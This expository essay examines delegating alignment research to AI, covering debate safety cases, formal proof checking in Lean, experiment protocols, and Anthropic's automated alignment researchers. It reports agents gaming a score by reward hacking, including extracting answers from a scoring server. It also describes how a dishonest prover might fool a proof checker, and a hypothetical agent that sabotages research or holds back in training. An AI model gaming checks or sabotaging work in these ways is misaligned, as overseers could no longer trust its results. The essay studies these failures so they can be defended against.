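Tests with language models have mostly used much smaller problems. In *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?* (2022), people split questions by hand, which improved the performance of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, by 24 percent. Some questions, such as which country New York is in, were too simple to split. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), researchers trained a model to divide AI-written programs into pieces so that non-experts could repair them. The pieces made little difference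 on problems that took the non-experts less than 25 minutes. On those that took more than 40 minutes, people worked faster and produced better programs. This is the most encouraging result for a team that has to check long answers.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compares direct questions with questions split into smaller ones, where people have verified the splits. The splits didn't supply knowledge that a model lacked, but they helped it respond that it didn't know. In a side experiment, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model, write the splits, and concluded that strong open models can produce usable ones in most cases. In Ought's 2019 attempt, GPT-2 had matched people's steps on numerical estimates only 15 percent of the time.

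So AI may soon be good at proposing splits, at least for familiar kinds of problems. But whoever splits a problem has much of the authority over the design. None of these studies split a research problem that nobody yet knew how to split well, so they provide little evidence about whether alignment can be split well.

### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is one attempt to divide the alignment problem. It outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection,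 and sends back something like a research paper. Its operators then reset the data centre.

The company trains the agent through debate. A "prover" breaks its answer into subclaims, an "estimator" assigns a probability to each, and a simulated human judge decides the last disputed point. The safety case has to establish four things:

- training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing its strategy;
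- at such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases;
- further training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit ε;
- errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues keep dividing each claim until they reach either evidence or a gap where evidence is missing. Some of the resulting questions would suit an AI, but others have no test for whether an answer is acceptable.

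| What the argument needs | A question for an AI | Possible acceptance test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can reach the equilibrium | Prove that an efficient pair exists | A proof checker | Whether ordinary training would find the pair |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as a judge who examined every argument and counterargument | Prove it for a given protocol | A proof checker | Whether that exhaustive process would itself find the truth |
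| The model doesn't avoid good strategies in training to stop people reinforcing them | Build models that do this on purpose and try to detect it | Detection rates on those models | How to rule it out in a model nobody has tampered with |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Compare judgements with known answers in mathematics | Rerun the comparison | Whether the result carries over to questions without known answers, and how few errors are few enough |
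| Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | Calculate the chance of Z errors in one run | Repeat the calculation | The value of Z, which comes from experts imagining attacks |

The proofs are the easiest to hand over. The sketch lacked a protocol, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) later supplied. In an older form of debate, a dishonest debater could win by breaking an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent couldn't find the false one, even knowing that it existed. Under the new protocol, an honest estimator can defeat any incorrect argument from a dishonest prover. To be useful as well as safe, the protocol also needs stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. Buhl and colleagues weren't sure how to support that condition, so they left its evidence box blank.

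Even the calculation in the last row requires people to choose how to model errors. Suppose a run has 200 actions, 1 percent of actions are bad, and sabotage takes 10 bad actions in one run (these figures are invented). If errors are independent, fewer than one run in 10,000 contains 10 or more of them. But an agent that behaved perfectly in four runs out of five and took 10 bad actions in the fifth would have the same average error rate, and its chance of sabotage would be one in five. An AI could do either calculation flawlessly, but people have to decide which one describes the danger. Here they would need a limit on errors in each run as well as on average.

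Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. A major gap, they say, is that nothing guarantees models won't hold back in training. Their split nevertheless became the basis for the alignment part of the institute's research agenda. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the wider approach because alignment safety cases are mostly written to justify a system after its development, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce hazards. A team that started from hazards might ask different questions, including more about how the system changes over years of use.

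The split leaves people to judge whether an exhaustive debate would find the truth, whether the list of failures is complete, and how much error is tolerable. These questions concern the link between the formal argument and the world, and proving the argument's other steps doesn't answer them.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The other architecture relies more heavily on proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a family of designs with three components. A *world model* describes how the AI system and its surroundings behave. A *safety specification* states a property the system should have. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

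For an insulin pump controlled by AI, the world model could be a set of equations for how food and insulin change a patient's blood sugar, and the specification could require that the sugar level never drop below a certain limit. The verifier would then prove that the level stays above the limit for any pattern of meals the equations allow. If the equations leave out alcohol, which can lower blood sugar, the proof remains valid but the patient may still collapse. Under the scheme, the world model should therefore cover every potential effect that bears on the specification, though it doesn't have to describe everything else. It should also err on the side of caution where feasible. The equations might, for instance, let blood sugar fall faster than doctors have ever seen it fall.

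This split follows Parnas's advice fairly well. People can replace the verifier without touching the specification, or improve the equations and run the proof again. Proving that a fixed system meets a fixed specification in a fixed world model is an ideal question for an AI. The specification is much harder to hand over. For the truthful model, it would have to define formally what it means for a model to believe something, which is the question the team had already decided to keep. The world model would have to include the people who read the answers and act on them.

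The world model remains the least developed component. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still describes a vision for the next generation of agents, in which an agent learns a world model that a verifier can analyse. It offers some grounds for hope, including ways to measure how far a learned model departs from the environment it simplifies. This suggests the scheme might suit narrow, well-understood systems like the pump before it suits a general-purpose AI.

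Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and argues that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe, so a team can't simply ask an AI for an accurate one and test its predictions. Yu follows a world model through six stages, from its training data to the feedback that updates it, and describes how an error at one stage can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. In Simon's terms, the interactions between these stages are strong. An AI could build any one stage to a specification, but testing each separately would miss the errors that pass between them.

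## Handing over proofs of statements that people wrote

Proofs of fixed statements were the easiest parts of both Guaranteed Safe AI and the debate sketch to hand over. But people still have to write the statements, and mathematicians regularly get them wrong, even for famous problems.

### From a conjecture to a checked proof

The work starts with a conjecture in ordinary language, such as the team's claim that a monitor with too high a miss rate would rarely do as well as theirs did in its trial. Somebody then translates the conjecture into a proof assistant, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. The projects described below all use Lean, whose library, Mathlib, already defines standard notions such as probability. The team defines anything else the statement needs and writes `sorry`, Lean's keyword for a gap, where the proof should go.

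The AI then searches for a proof. To test current models in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave an AI agent a command line, a copy of Lean, a computer algebra system and 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet connection. The agent wrote and revised proofs in Lean until it had a complete one or ran out of time or money. It could prove either the conjecture or its negation. The team should allow this too, because a disproof would show that the team's design relies on something false.

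A checking program then examines the finished proof. In Lean, this is the kernel, a small program at the core of the system that tests each inference against a fixed set of logical rules. It accepts or rejects a proof on those rules alone, however long or strange the proof is.

People also have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture they had in mind. They should check this before the search, so that the AI doesn't try to prove the wrong statement, and again afterwards, because a proof can expose a mistake in the statement. For example, an assumption that the proof never uses may be unnecessary or written incorrectly.

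### What the checker guarantees

A team that doesn't trust the AI has to expect attempts to fool the checker. Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, use a checker called Comparator. It is designed to withstand a prover that is trying to cheat. People give Comparator the trusted statement, and the AI submits only the text of its proof.

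| What a dishonest prover might try | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Alter its own copy of Lean, Mathlib or the statement | Comparator uses clean copies in a separate container |
| Hide code that runs while Lean compiles the proof | Comparator compiles the proof in a sandbox and reaches its verdict outside it |
| Prove a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture | The proved statement must be identical to the trusted one |
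| Redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial | Every definition the statement depends on must match the trusted version |
| Assume the result as an axiom, or leave a `sorry` in the proof | Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Switch off the kernel while compiling | Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again |

People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. A commenter on Barstad's *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* warned that a very capable AI could exploit a flaw in the program that checks its answers. That risk remains, but specialists can study these few programs for years, and because the same programs check every proof, this is far less work than studying each proof.

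When Comparator accepts a proof, people know that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. They don't know whether the statement matches what they meant, whether its assumptions hold for any real system, or whether the AI's explanation for human readers is correct.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example of a wrong argument that led to a valid Lean proof. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a GPT-6 Astra model a deliberately wrong proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

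Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in a much larger case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in a finite time. It published a written paper and a Lean version. One lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5 because its proof takes a different route. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

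A mismatch like this is harmless if the team uses only the theorem, as the release rule does with the monitor's guarantee. But if somebody takes an intermediate estimate from the written proof, perhaps to work out how many false reports the next trial needs, the team would also need a checked version of that estimate.

### The record on open problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and a second system together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. A successor, AlphaProof Nexus, attempted all 353 statements that volunteers had by then written in Lean for research problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and resolved nine.

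Adamczewski and Bloom say results like this are hard to interpret because companies announce successes but rarely failures, and often don't disclose the cost or how much people helped. So they fixed a list of conjectures in advance. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the 68 conjectures that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems still open. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

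A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, disproving one conjecture for 218 dollars and proving another for 247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. The evaluation software had calculated Astra's costs at an older model's prices, so Astra's attempts ran on nearly twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded a third success, the disproof of a conjecture from 1931, because it had cost 405 dollars.

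They made further, less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different configurations. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It succeeded every time on two of them but only once in three attempts on two others, so a single failure is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a resolution in the main test at about 10,000 dollars, which could be cheap for a lemma that a design depends on. The lemmas needed for alignment may also be much easier than conjectures that experts have failed to resolve for decades. However, Astra's other 66 attempts all reached the spending limit without a verified proof, and a team with that result wouldn't know whether its lemma was false, too hard, or just laborious to prove in Lean. A model may find the right argument and still fail because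 Mathlib lacks the standard results that the argument uses. This could happen often in alignment, where the team would have to write many of the definitions itself.

People can also ask AI to put an existing proof into Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that did this for seven theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in about 27,000 lines of Lean. Checking proofs in Lean is valuable because AI's unchecked proofs are often wrong or beside the point. *LeanMarathon* cites a Google DeepMind study that judged only 6.5 percent of 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems "meaningfully correct". For the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI's model spent 88 hours finding the solution and then about 17 hours writing and verifying the Lean version, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

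OpenAI has since published far more than people can review quickly. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the model was given roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said an internal audit found the error, though other reports credit outside experts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

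Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that only about 42 percent of the main results had Lean versions. In the same report, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought that some proofs without Lean versions would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

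Several mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or ran against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had generated them, and OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this. If they are right, the model did more than prove statements that people wrote. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". A team that accepts lemmas chosen by an AI has let the AI determine what the design will rely on, even if every proof is valid.

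### Proofs of the wrong statement

The Formal Conjectures library holds 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. In *Formal Conjectures* (2026), its maintainers at Google DeepMind and several universities report fixing 291 "misformalizations", statements that didn't faithfully capture the intended mathematics. Most were translation errors, in which someone wrote an accurate informal statement incorrectly in Lean. In other cases the informal statement had left something out or was itself mistaken. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics read every contribution, but they evidently don't catch every error.

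The maintainers now run AlphaProof and other provers over the library regularly, and most of the resulting proofs and disproofs reveal misformalizations. A team that gets a quick proof of a lemma it expected to be hard therefore has reason to reread the statement.

Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, to prove the library's version of Erdős problem 124, which at first contained an unintended extra assumption. An extra assumption can make a problem easier, and the AI could legitimately have used this one, but its proof happened not to need it.

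Other misstatements led people to claim more than they had proved, or left them unsure what they had proved. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle on 4 January 2026. The website worded the problem vaguely, and the proof settled a reading that Erdős may not have intended. Two days later, after further work with GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle produced another formal proof, and the problem now counts as solved.

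*Formal Conjectures* credits AlphaProof Nexus with resolving nine Erdős problems, and all nine proofs passed the checker. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements come from only seven problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four. One of the other three, problem 741, asks about the "density" of sets of numbers. The system disproved the claim for one definition of density and proved it for another, and a third version remains open. It settled two of the three parts of problem 12, and only a variant of problem 138.

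A formal statement can also lose the difficulty of the original. Vaught's conjecture is that if uncountably many essentially different countable structures satisfy a given set of axioms, there are as many of them as there are real numbers. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI, rejected a formal version because it follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis, which is that no infinite size lies between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers. The conjecture is hard because mathematicians want it proved without that hypothesis.

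In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, and described this as part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes unless further properties are also proved. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he adds that the committee's assessments of this result mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with OpenAI's written claims. That check is necessary, but if Woit is right, it can't show whether the claims answer the question that mathematicians asked.

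AI can help find these mistakes too. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), report that GPT-5 corrected a misprint in the statement of Erdős problem 1041. Eighteen of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős came from an automatic translation system, and Bloom compared each with the original problem. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no computer program could translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out an expert checking a ten-line statement.

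Fixing the statement before anyone attempts a proof is the best protection in the cases reviewed here. OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes uses a statement that was already in Formal Conjectures, with changes only to notation and other technicalities. People could therefore rule out that OpenAI had adjusted the statement to fit what its model could prove. Experts still have to read the statement closely, and far fewer people will have read an alignment team's new lemma than a problem by Erdős.

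### The monitor lemma

Suppose the team expects to retrain its model many times and doesn't want to build a new monitor each time. It hopes to prove that one monitor will work for every model in F, the class of models the training recipe could produce. For a monitor m and a model f, let miss(m, f) be the share of f's false reports that m fails to flag, and alarm(m, f) the share of f's truthful answers that m flags by mistake. The lemma has to limit false alarms as well as misses, because a monitor that flags every answer never misses a false report.

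Someone on the team summarises the hope as "every model has a monitor that catches its false reports", and a colleague translates this sentence into Lean. Below, ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every" and ∧ means "and".

```
meant:    ∃ m, ∀ f ∈ F, miss m f ≤ 0.01 ∧ alarm m f ≤ 0.05
written:  ∀ f ∈ F, ∃ m, miss m f ≤ 0.01 ∧ alarm m f ≤ 0.05
```

As written, the lemma lets the choice of monitor depend on the model. This makes it nearly trivial, and the proof takes only a few lines. For any model f, the monitor can have a complete list of f's answers to the neutral versions of the questions and flag any answer that contradicts the list. The team defined a false report as an answer that contradicts the model's neutral one, so this monitor catches every false report and raises no false alarms, and both shares are 0.

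The checker would accept the proof, which shows only that each model has a monitor made for it alone. People couldn't build that monitor without already knowing all of the model's neutral answers. The team might mistakenly conclude that it could keep one monitor through every round of retraining.

The statement the team meant may well be false. Suppose F contains two models, A and B, that give identical answers whenever a user puts pressure on them. A gives the same answers without pressure, so all its answers are truthful. B gives the opposite answers without pressure, so every answer it gives under pressure is a false report. A monitor that reads only the question and the answer can't tell the models apart, so it flags the same share x of the answers from each. Then

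alarm(m, A) = x and miss(m, B) = 1 − x.

No monitor can both miss at most 1 percent of B's false reports and keep false alarms on A at 5 percent or less, because the first requires flagging at least 99 percent of the answers and the second requires flagging at most 5 percent.

An AI that could prove either the lemma or its negation would probably find this counterexample. The counterexample would be more useful to the team than the proof they had hoped for, because it shows that the monitor needs more information than the interface provides. The team could let the monitor send the model a neutral version of each question and compare the replies. One monitor would then work for every model in F, though only under the team's debatable definition of belief. Whether to change the interface is a design decision, so it stays with people.

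The example can also lead people to make contradictory assumptions. Model A never gives a false report, so miss(m, A) is zero divided by zero, which Lean treats as 0 by convention. Somebody who doesn't want to rely on that convention might assume that every model in F gives a false report on at least one question in 1,000. Elsewhere in the file, a colleague has assumed that F contains a perfectly truthful model, since producing one is the aim of the training. Each assumption looks reasonable, but together they require the truthful model's false-report rate to be both 0 and at least 0.001.

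A theorem of the form "if these assumptions hold, then C" is false only if there is a case where the assumptions hold and C doesn't. Here no case satisfies the assumptions, so the theorem is true whatever C is. An AI could use these assumptions to prove that the monitor misses none of the false reports, and also that it misses all of them. Comparator would accept both proofs, because it blocks axioms that the prover adds but not assumptions in the statement that people gave it as trusted.

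The team could ask an AI to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. If the AI succeeds, the team has found the error, but if it fails, the assumptions may still contradict one another. The team could get a more conclusive answer by asking for an example, written in Lean, of a class of models that meets every assumption. If the kernel accepts the example, the assumptions don't contradict one another (provided Lean's own axioms are consistent). The example should resemble the models the team cares about, because a class containing one absurd model would also pass.

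The team can catch the swapped order in a similar way, by trying the statement on a case where it knows the answer. If it knows that no monitor can handle both A and B, but an AI proves the lemma for the class containing only those two, then the lemma is misstated. Formal Conjectures takes the same precaution, and more than a third of its statements are tests and basic facts that help check whether definitions behave as people expect.

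### From a true theorem to a trained network

The team's earlier claim, about missing 50 of 10,000 false reports, has no such defects. It is true, and an AI could prove it, but it applies only if the team drew the reports independently. Suppose they came from 200 questions, each reworded 50 times, and the monitor catches either all the rewordings of a question or none. The 50 misses then come from a single question. A monitor that misses just over 1 percent of questions would miss at most one of the 200 about 40 percent of the time, more often than the one time in 100 that the team relied on.

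Other theorems do apply, but their conclusions are too weak to use. Suppose the team trained the monitor on the same false reports that it used to measure the miss rate. The claim above doesn't cover this, because the training selected a monitor that does well on exactly those reports. A standard theorem gets round the problem by covering every monitor that the training could have produced. If there are K possible monitors and n independent false reports, then with 99 percent confidence none of them has a true miss rate that exceeds its measured rate by more than

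√(ln(100K) / 2n).

If the monitor is a small network with a million parameters of 16 bits each, K can be as large as 2^16,000,000. With 10,000 false reports the formula gives about 23.5, so the theorem guarantees that the true miss rate is at most 2,350 percentage points above the measured one. The team would need about 220 billion false reports to bring this down to half a point. Sharper theorems exist, and the team should work out what figure a theorem would give before it pays anyone to prove it. Measuring the miss rate on fresh false reports avoids the problem.

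A theorem may also hold only above a size that nobody can specify. Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture shows that certain sets of numbers exist for arbitrarily large n, but in its current form it does not show how large n must be. Bloom expects that a little more work could fix this, and mathematicians can wait. But a guarantee for "sufficiently large" networks might apply only to networks larger than any company will ever build. The team should therefore put explicit numbers into the statement, even though this usually makes the proof harder.

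The monitor lemma also applies only if the model that reaches users belongs to F. The team can define F as every model its training recipe could produce, which makes membership almost certain, but mathematicians know too little about what training produces to prove much about such a class. Or it can define F by a property that makes the proof easy, such as giving opposite answers to a neutral question and its pressured version on at most 2 percent of topics. Somebody then has to measure that property on the actual model, and again whenever the model changes.

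## Handing over parameter sweeps and ablations under a fixed protocol

An experiment's result depends partly on chance, unlike a proof checker's, which is the same every time. Two training runs with identical settings can produce different models, so a team that delegates experiments has to decide beforehand how the AI will run them and what will count as evidence.

A parameter sweep varies one setting and records what changes, such as when the team trains its truthful model with several values of the penalty weight λ. An ablation removes one part of a system and records what gets worse. Training with λ = 0 is both one end of the sweep and an ablation, because it removes the penalty from the reward rule.

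People can misread ablations when the parts being tested overlap. If two groups of training questions teach the model the same lesson, removing either one changes little, and someone who looks at the two results separately may conclude that neither group matters. Removing a training step also shortens training, so the team has to specify whether the remaining steps get the time saved.

### What people fix beforehand

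Suppose the team extends its sweep from five values of λ to twelve, including 0. It tests each trained model on deliberately hard questions, to which a model trained without the penalty gives false reports about 20 percent of the time. Before the AI starts, the team writes a protocol that fixes:

- the hypothesis: at least one value of λ lowers the false-report rate by three points or more without making answers much worse;
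- the metric: the percentage of pressured questions that get a false report, with a minimum score for answer quality;
- the data splits: one set of questions for training, another for choosing λ, and a third that the AI never sees;
- the number of random seeds: five for each value of λ (a seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples);
- the stopping rule: the sweep ends after 60 runs, whatever the results;
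- the analysis: the winner is the λ with the lowest average over its five seeds, and runs that collapse stay in the average.

Without the stopping rule, the AI could test for an effect after each batch of runs and stop as soon as it found one. If there is no real effect and it tests five times at the usual 5 percent significance level, it has about a 14 percent chance of finding one anyway. The rule about collapsed runs matters just as much. Suppose that at the largest λ, four runs each have a false-report rate of 12 percent and the fifth collapses, with a rate of 60 percent. The average is 21.6 percent with the collapsed run and 12 percent without it, so leaving it out makes a harmful setting look like the best one.

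For this reason, an example protocol in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) forbids dropping failed seeds. It also has people choose the method for comparison and its settings before the search begins. *TRIZ^a* (2026) uses a "frozen contract" that also covers the data version, preprocessing, computing budget, treatment of missing results and code. A program condenses the contract into a short fingerprint. Changing any item changes the fingerprint and creates a new protocol, so nobody can adjust the rules and present the result as if it came from the old ones.

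A fixed protocol can contain errors, though. The AI company Prime Intellect gave agents a speedrun, a challenge to train a model as fast as possible. The estimate of run-to-run noise it gave them was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs the agents measured the noise themselves, and those runs clustered at the top of the results. In 42 runs they also discovered that repeating a recipe with the same seed changes the result slightly, because the chips are not perfectly deterministic. This noise is much smaller than the noise between seeds, so the agents could compare two recipes with fewer training runs by giving them the same seed. A team would do well to let the AI criticise a protocol before settling on it.

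### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose λ has no effect at all, and the false-report rates of runs with the same settings vary with a standard deviation of two points. An average over five seeds then has a standard deviation of 2/√5, or about 0.89 points. With normally distributed noise, the lowest of twelve such averages lies about 1.63 standard deviations below the true rate, and

1.63 × 0.89 ≈ 1.5.

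The winning λ will therefore seem to reduce false reports by about 1.5 points, although every value of λ does equally well. This can happen even if the AI made no mistakes and hid nothing, because the team picked the lowest of twelve averages and trusted that figure.

The illusion grows with the number of attempts and shrinks with the number of seeds. An unattended agent might try 150 variants with one run each and report the best. Even if none of the variants has an effect, the best will score about 2.6 standard deviations above average, or more than five points here. Significance tests don't help unless they correct for the number of attempts. If twelve useless settings are tested independently at the 5 percent level, at least one will pass 46 percent of the time, just as one of five weak models would probably pass the release test by luck.

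The team can remove the bias from picking the best result by retraining with the winning λ and with λ = 0, using seeds that weren't in the sweep. If λ has no effect, the expected difference then falls from 1.5 points to zero, because the new runs don't include the lucky seeds that made that value win. But detecting a real difference of 1.5 points 80% of the time would take about 28 new runs for each of the two values, nearly as many as in the whole sweep.

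Selection also exaggerates real effects. If the true effects of the twelve values have a standard deviation of one point, the winning value will appear about 2.2 points better than average when it is really about 1.2 points better.

Fresh seeds don't protect against choosing a λ that happens to suit the test questions, since the new models are tested on the same questions. To guard against that, the team needs questions that played no part in choosing λ. If the team wants one good model, it can legitimately pick the best of many runs and confirm the choice on fresh questions, because a lucky seed may have produced a better model. If it wants to know which λ to use whenever it retrains, it needs fresh seeds too.

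In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), agents tried to improve a prediction program by tuning it on data from 2006. On separate data from 2006, the 446 runs that followed the rules improved the program's score by 0.028 on average, and none made it worse. On data from 2007, the average gain was 0.0092, about a third as large, and 33 runs did worse than the starting program. Taking the best of three attempts added 0.0081 on the separate 2006 data but only 0.0022 on the 2007 data. So the agents had tuned the program partly to the year, which a separate sample from the same year could not reveal. For the same reason, the team should draw its final questions from the situations in which people will use the model, instead of setting aside a random part of the data set.

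Agents' improvements can still be real. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote software to analyse recordings of Quran recitation. A gap between agents that had looked decisive disappeared on held-out data, but the best program still did about ten times better on that data than the hand-built software it later replaced.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and revise alignment experiments. People set the score used to judge the experiments and left most of the rest to the agents.

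The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI smarter than they are. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was one with 4 billion. On the main data set, the models had to judge which of two chat responses was better.

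The metric was "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (a − w) / (s − w),

where w is the weak teacher's performance, s is the performance of the strong model when it learns from correct answers, and a is its performance when it learns from the teacher by the method under test. If the teacher scores 60 percent and the strong model could reach 80, a method that brings it to 70 has a PGR of 0.5 (these figures are invented).

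Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had an isolated workspace, and all nine shared findings on a forum.

The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is large, but the comparison was uneven because the people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked for far more hours. The agents never received the correct answers for the test questions, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, which people use to choose between methods. The 0.97 was therefore selected for being the highest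 score on the same data used to measure it.

The results on other data sets are better evidence. Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on judging mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting the settings for each data set but not the methods. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. According to Wen and colleagues, it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

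Wen and colleagues applied an agent's method to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and the improvement of half a point was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal they drew from the model was too weak, because they tried only one simple way of asking it which response was better. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results "vanished in production". Since Wen and colleagues transferred only one method, it is unclear whether the others would have done better. Still, Anthropic concedes that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

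The agents also cheated, or "reward hacked", which means that they raised the score without solving the problem. They found several ways to do it:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests and so found out directly which ones worked. They also worked out which language model had written each solution, since some models were right more often than others.
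- Agents trained with many seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one, then repeated the process. This is the selection problem from the sweep, compounded over several rounds.
- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server. They submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the version with the higher score revealed the right answer. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

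The team had not predicted these tricks, and when it patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used such hacks, which is reassuring about the published scores, but people can disqualify only the hacks they notice. Some exploits also worked on the study's harder test questions, which were meant to differ from the training data, so a single extra test set was not enough to expose them.

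### What people decided there and what they left open

Wen and colleagues describe the problem as "outcome-gradable", and Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. People made the main design decision, which was choosing that measure. The table compares the study with the team's sweep of λ.

| Item in the protocol | Sweep of λ | Weak-to-strong study |
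|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | People write it | Agents proposed their own, from vague starting directions that people had assigned |
| Metric | People choose it | People chose PGR |
| Data splits | People make them, and the AI never uses the final set | People made them, but agents could score themselves on the test set without limit |
| Random seeds | Five per value | Agents decided (one method combined 16) |
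| Stopping rule | 60 runs | No fixed number of experiments or submissions |
| Analysis | People write the rule for picking a winner | Agents analysed their own results, and people tested selected methods on new data |

The study therefore gave agents much more design authority than a sweep does. The agents chose the training method, which in the running example would mean replacing the reward rule instead of only measuring one number in it. People could still reject a method, and for now they can do so in practice. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. They expect harder-to-verify ideas if people reward only the final score.

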